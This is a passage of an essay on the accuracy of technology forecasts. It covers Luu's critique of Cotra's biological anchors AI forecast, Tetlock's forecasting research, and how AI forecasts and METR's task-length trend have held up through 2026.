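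Luu objects that the 80% depends heavily on the future price of computing. The model gives a 34% chance by 2100 if computers never improve and 88% if computing becomes free and unlimited. Cotra expected the amount of computing a dollar buys to grow by a factor of a million and considered a factor of ten thousand conservative. Luu sees no basis for either number and notes that Cotra isn't an expert on chips. The model also turns this uncertain guess into a fairly confident probability. Luu says simply guessing 80% would be more honest.

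Luu writes that chances of 10%, 50% or 80% for transformative AI by 2100 would all sound plausible to him, so he isn't claiming that it is far off. He adds that people who work on AI can probably guess better than he can.

Luu had originally made a stronger claim, that the model's output made no sense. In that version of the essay, he wrote that a 144-fold improvement in the price of computing gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and that a further sixfold improvement raised it to 52%. Another 10,000-fold improvement, which completed the full improvement Cotra expected, raised it only to 78%. It would be very strange if a sixfold improvement mattered almost as much as a 10,000-fold one.

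A LessWrong commenter, who disclosed being married to Cotra, found the mistake. Luu had misread numbers taken from nostalgebraist's critique. The 34% was for no improvement, not for a 144-fold improvement. The first step was therefore an 864-fold improvement, or nearly three factors of ten, and it added 18 percentage points. The second step was four factors of ten and added 26 points. Both steps added between six and seven points per tenfold improvement, which is how a sensible model of this kind should behave.

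ESRogs, another forum member, told Luu about the error. Luu corrected the essay and called the error "fairly major", but said it didn't affect his conclusion because he had picked this example from many. In the corrected version he still calls the model "nonsense", though he has lost his main support for that word. His remaining complaint is that the price of computing was a guess.

The commenter replied that the guess about computing prices wasn't arbitrary, because physics limits how cheap computing can get and ordinary technological progress will probably make it cheaper than it is now. The commenter added that the guess matters much less for the next 10 or 20 years than for 2100, and that the uncertainty about how much computation AI needs is far larger than the uncertainty about chips. That is a fair defense of the near-term forecast, but Luu was mostly criticizing the 80% forecast for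 2100, where the price of computing makes a large difference.

### How the forecast has held up

Nobody can yet grade Cotra's forecast as Luu graded Kurzweil's, because the year by which she gave transformative AI an even chance is still almost three decades away. But people can now check the growth rates she assumed. Alexander (2026) does so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her estimate up to 2040.

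Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a model by Tom Davidson, which updated Cotra's work to include AI speeding up its own development. Crox compared the model's assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold each year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

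Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had written was the part she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She lowered the rate to about 30% a year because she suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow, well-defined task. The real figure was about 200%. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while there was still much to gain at the frontier.

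Luu was right that a single poorly supported number could ruin the forecast, but he wrongly singled out the price of computing, on which Cotra and Davidson came close. Nostalgebraist also concentrated on computing prices, but mentioned in passing how little work had gone into the estimate for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did better. With two more years of data than Cotra, he guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also called the model overconfident because it used single values for quantities like this one instead of ranges. His criticism is close to Luu's complaint about disappearing uncertainty, and the results support it. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

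Luu's comparison with Kurzweil has held up less well. Kurzweil exaggerated growth and so predicted changes too early, whereas Cotra adjusted her least certain number towards slower growth and got a date that now looks too late. Some critics suspect a different bias, because a foundation's researcher would feel pressure to arrive at a date that didn't sound absurd. Alexander doubts this because Cotra was using practically the only existing study of the subject. The critics answer that she also changed several other assumptions when she later revised her forecast, so the model could always have produced an earlier date.

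The case also complicates Luu's warnings about extending growth curves. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that Cotra's whole method was unsound, partly because he expected some new approach to AI to make her calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such approach has emerged and that progress has come mostly from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Others disagree, pointing to AI models that, since around 2024, have used extra computation to work through each answer. Cotra's calculations had no term for this extra computation. Alexander considers it a real change, but too small to explain much of the forecast's error, which comes mainly from her estimate of algorithmic progress.

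## What forecasting tournaments and measured trends show

Luu graded about a dozen forecasters by himself. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected forecasts from hundreds of experts and thousands of volunteers on questions he wrote so that anyone could check the answers. Luu mostly agrees with Tetlock's popular book *Superforecasting* about what works. But Tetlock's first large study raises a problem for Luu's conclusion that deep knowledge of a subject makes people good at predicting it.

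### Hedgehogs and foxes

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented on politics and economics or gave advice about them for a living. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, they made more than 80,000 probability estimates. They typically divided 100% among three possibilities, such as whether a country's growth rate or military spending would stay about the same, rise or fall. Someone who knew nothing could put a third on each, and Tetlock used that as his standard for chance.

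On average, the experts did about as well as chance. There was no subject in which they clearly beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the recent trend.

Tetlock also asked the experts about subjects outside their own field, and they did about as well as inside it. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did much worse than the experts, so some knowledge did help. But expertise beyond roughly what a careful newspaper reader would know added very little.

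How the experts reasoned mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire about their thinking style to place them on a scale between hedgehogs, who reason from one big theory, and foxes, who combine many partial ones. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes forecast better, and whether an expert was left-wing or right-wing mattered little. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs making long-term predictions within their own specialty, where they knew enough to explain away anything that didn't fit their theory.

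This evidence strongly supports Luu's criticism of big ideas, and it comes from a much larger sample than his and a different subject. It also counts against his advice to rely on deep expertise, at least in politics and economics.

### The Brier score

Tetlock grades probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Tetlock's books add up the error for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these numbers.)

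Luu's percentages measure how many predictions came true, and they can't be converted into Brier scores, which also depend on the probability given to each prediction. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right but gave no probabilities, so his Brier score can't be calculated. It would be 0.93, almost the worst possible, if he was certain of all 59, and about 0.06, which is excellent, if he had thought each had a 7% chance.

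Both measures also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster can get a very good Brier score by giving a 1% chance to events that rarely happen, and Caplan could win 23 bets by choosing careless opponents. Tetlock deals with this by comparing people who answered the same questions, but Luu's forecasters each chose their own.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's second large project was more encouraging. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers. The tournament had about 500 questions, most of them about events between a month and a year away. The volunteers could change their probabilities as news came in.

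After the first year, the project took the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. About 70% of them stayed among the best from one year to the next, whereas most should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. By the second year, the project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 78%.

Few of the superforecasters were specialists in what they predicted. They looked up how often similar events had happened, broke questions into parts, and changed their estimates often, by small amounts. According to Luu's notes on *Superforecasting*, the typical superforecaster was at about the 80th percentile for intelligence, compared with the 70th for the other volunteers. Tetlock found that a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself was about three times as strong a predictor of success as intelligence.

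### Where Luu and Tetlock differ

Luu and Tetlock agree that good forecasters study the details and review their mistakes, as Yegge did when he said readers had graded him too kindly. They also agree that stating probabilities is useful, though Luu objects to adding them to a weak argument afterwards.

Superforecasters answered narrow questions with a deadline, while the futurists and Microsoft's leaders described what the world would be like. Narrow questions are far easier to grade, but even a hundred accurate answers about next year's elections wouldn't much help Luu's readers, who wanted to choose what to work on for the next few decades.

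The two also disagree about how far ahead anyone can forecast. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and he wrote that nobody has shown they can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. Luu thinks some of the good predictors he studied did predict further ahead than that. He suggests their task was easier because many of their predictions were about whether a trend would continue. In 1980 someone could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep shrinking until a handheld one outperformed that decade's supercomputers. By contrast, the Arab Spring, Tetlock's example of an unpredictable event, depended on a string of coincidences.

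Later work by Tetlock partly supports Luu here. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. So expertise can help over decades, but only on some subjects, and it's hard to know in advance which ones.

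Luu says his findings on expertise differ from Tetlock's because Tetlock studied people who mostly made predictions outside their own field. That is true of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, but *Expert Political Judgment* tested experts inside their field and found hardly any benefit from expertise. Sampling alone could explain much of the gap, because Tetlock scored every expert who took part, including those who were wrong, whereas Luu picked his experts because he remembered them being right. Luu's experts may also have had a better kind of knowledge, since Microsoft's leaders had private data and could influence the outcome, and technology may be more predictable than politics.

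### Tests of trend extrapolation

Trend extrapolation has had some famous successes, though Luu criticizes it in his essay. Moore's law is the best known. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the revised prediction was roughly right for decades.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives background that makes Moore's law less impressive as a forecast. Moore had tracked several measures, including cost per transistor, number of pins and circuit speed, and the transistor count was the one that fit a neat curve. The American chip industry later wrote the law into its official roadmap, so companies were working to make the prediction come true, which is rare for a trend.

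Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe a forecast from the first edition of a standard AI textbook, published in 1995. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They were looking only two years ahead, and they had thirty years of data on a rating scale that applied to both humans and machines, whereas most forecasts about AI have had no comparable data.

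Anyone can collect successes like these, and Luu accuses the futurists of doing so. A fair test applies a forecasting method to a whole set of technologies, including the ones that disappoint. Jing Meng and colleagues ran such a test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). They compared older expert estimates of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from four statistical models, which used only data from before the forecast date. Some of the models assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, and others that costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

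The actual costs fell inside the models' ranges much more often than inside the experts', and the models' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods usually predicted too little progress.

This contradicts Luu less than it might seem to. The models produced a range of outcomes based on how irregular past progress had been, and Luu says a sensible forecast of computer chips in 2000 would have needed such a range. Kurzweil drew a single curve and adjusted it upwards. A mechanical rule would have prevented that mistake because it leaves the forecaster no room to raise the result.

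### Superforecasters and experts on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, compared superforecasters with specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 169 people 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

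Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored these rules, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

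On AI the two groups did differ. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
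| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, as Luu would expect, but they still did badly. Treated as a yes-or-no question, the Olympiad result gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95, both much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. The four questions are closely related. If AI had advanced slowly after 2022, all four would probably have had the opposite outcome, and the superforecasters would have scored better. The questions are therefore better treated as one test of how fast AI would improve than as four separate tests of expertise.

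Forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups made the futurists' mistake of expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

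### AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts from people who follow AI closely have been better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers what the year would bring, and 421 people answered. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

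| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
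| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of these forecasts were nearly exact, though OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was open. The largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from respondents' reasons that many of them relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. For revenue, many people did extend a trend, of doubling or tripling each year, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

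Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report Luu had called nonsense, came third of the 421. Her result makes it harder to blame the report's faults on her being a poor forecaster in general, though it doesn't show that her forecast for 2100 is sound. Luu would expect good results from someone who knows a field well, as Cotra did by 2025.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Luu counts near misses as misses, which gives the report an accuracy of 48%. That is almost the same as Yegge's, even though he was predicting five to ten years ahead.

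Most forecasters expected less AI progress than AI Digest's readers did, and were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well.

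Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the experts and superforecasters on the same panel expected. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, and in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

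That last figure fits poorly with Luu's argument. The researchers, who had all published at leading conferences, had far more than a cocktail party understanding of AI, yet they were off by nearly thirty years. Knowing how a technology works evidently wasn't enough for them to predict how fast it would improve. Todd blames his own misses on a more specific error. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

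Kurzweil's habit of assuming that growth would speed up would have served an AI forecaster well in this period, because AI progress did accelerate. The closest modern equivalent is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Todd puts actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario's first year, found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete, an important measure, had grown at 1.04 times the pace in the underlying model. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which contained an error but is what a strict reader would grade.

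The scenario's writers had one big idea, but they also knew the field in detail, so we can't tell from their success which of the two helped them. A big idea will also look good in any area where it happens to hold, and Kurzweil applied his to life expectancy, nanotubes and the economy as well as to AI.

### What the task-length curve can support

Many current AI forecasts rest on a single graph from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half of the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubles every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days from 2023 on. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6 and 7 over a year, so forecasters have to choose which period to extrapolate from.

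Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case the faster pace continued, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

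The individual points on the graph are imprecise. For the 12-hour model, the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty, often a factor of two either way, to having only about 230 tasks. The slope is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

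But equal steps along the curve don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past the easier range.

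The curve's meaning for ordinary work is less certain. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and some that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extension of METR's curve with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extended curve gives the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central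 estimate for real research work, which would be about 12 minutes.

Naam's comparison depends on converting scores from a different index into task lengths, and he had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Even if the true gap is much smaller, someone could predict METR's curve perfectly and still be wrong about how much work AI will take over, much as Dixon was about phone lines.
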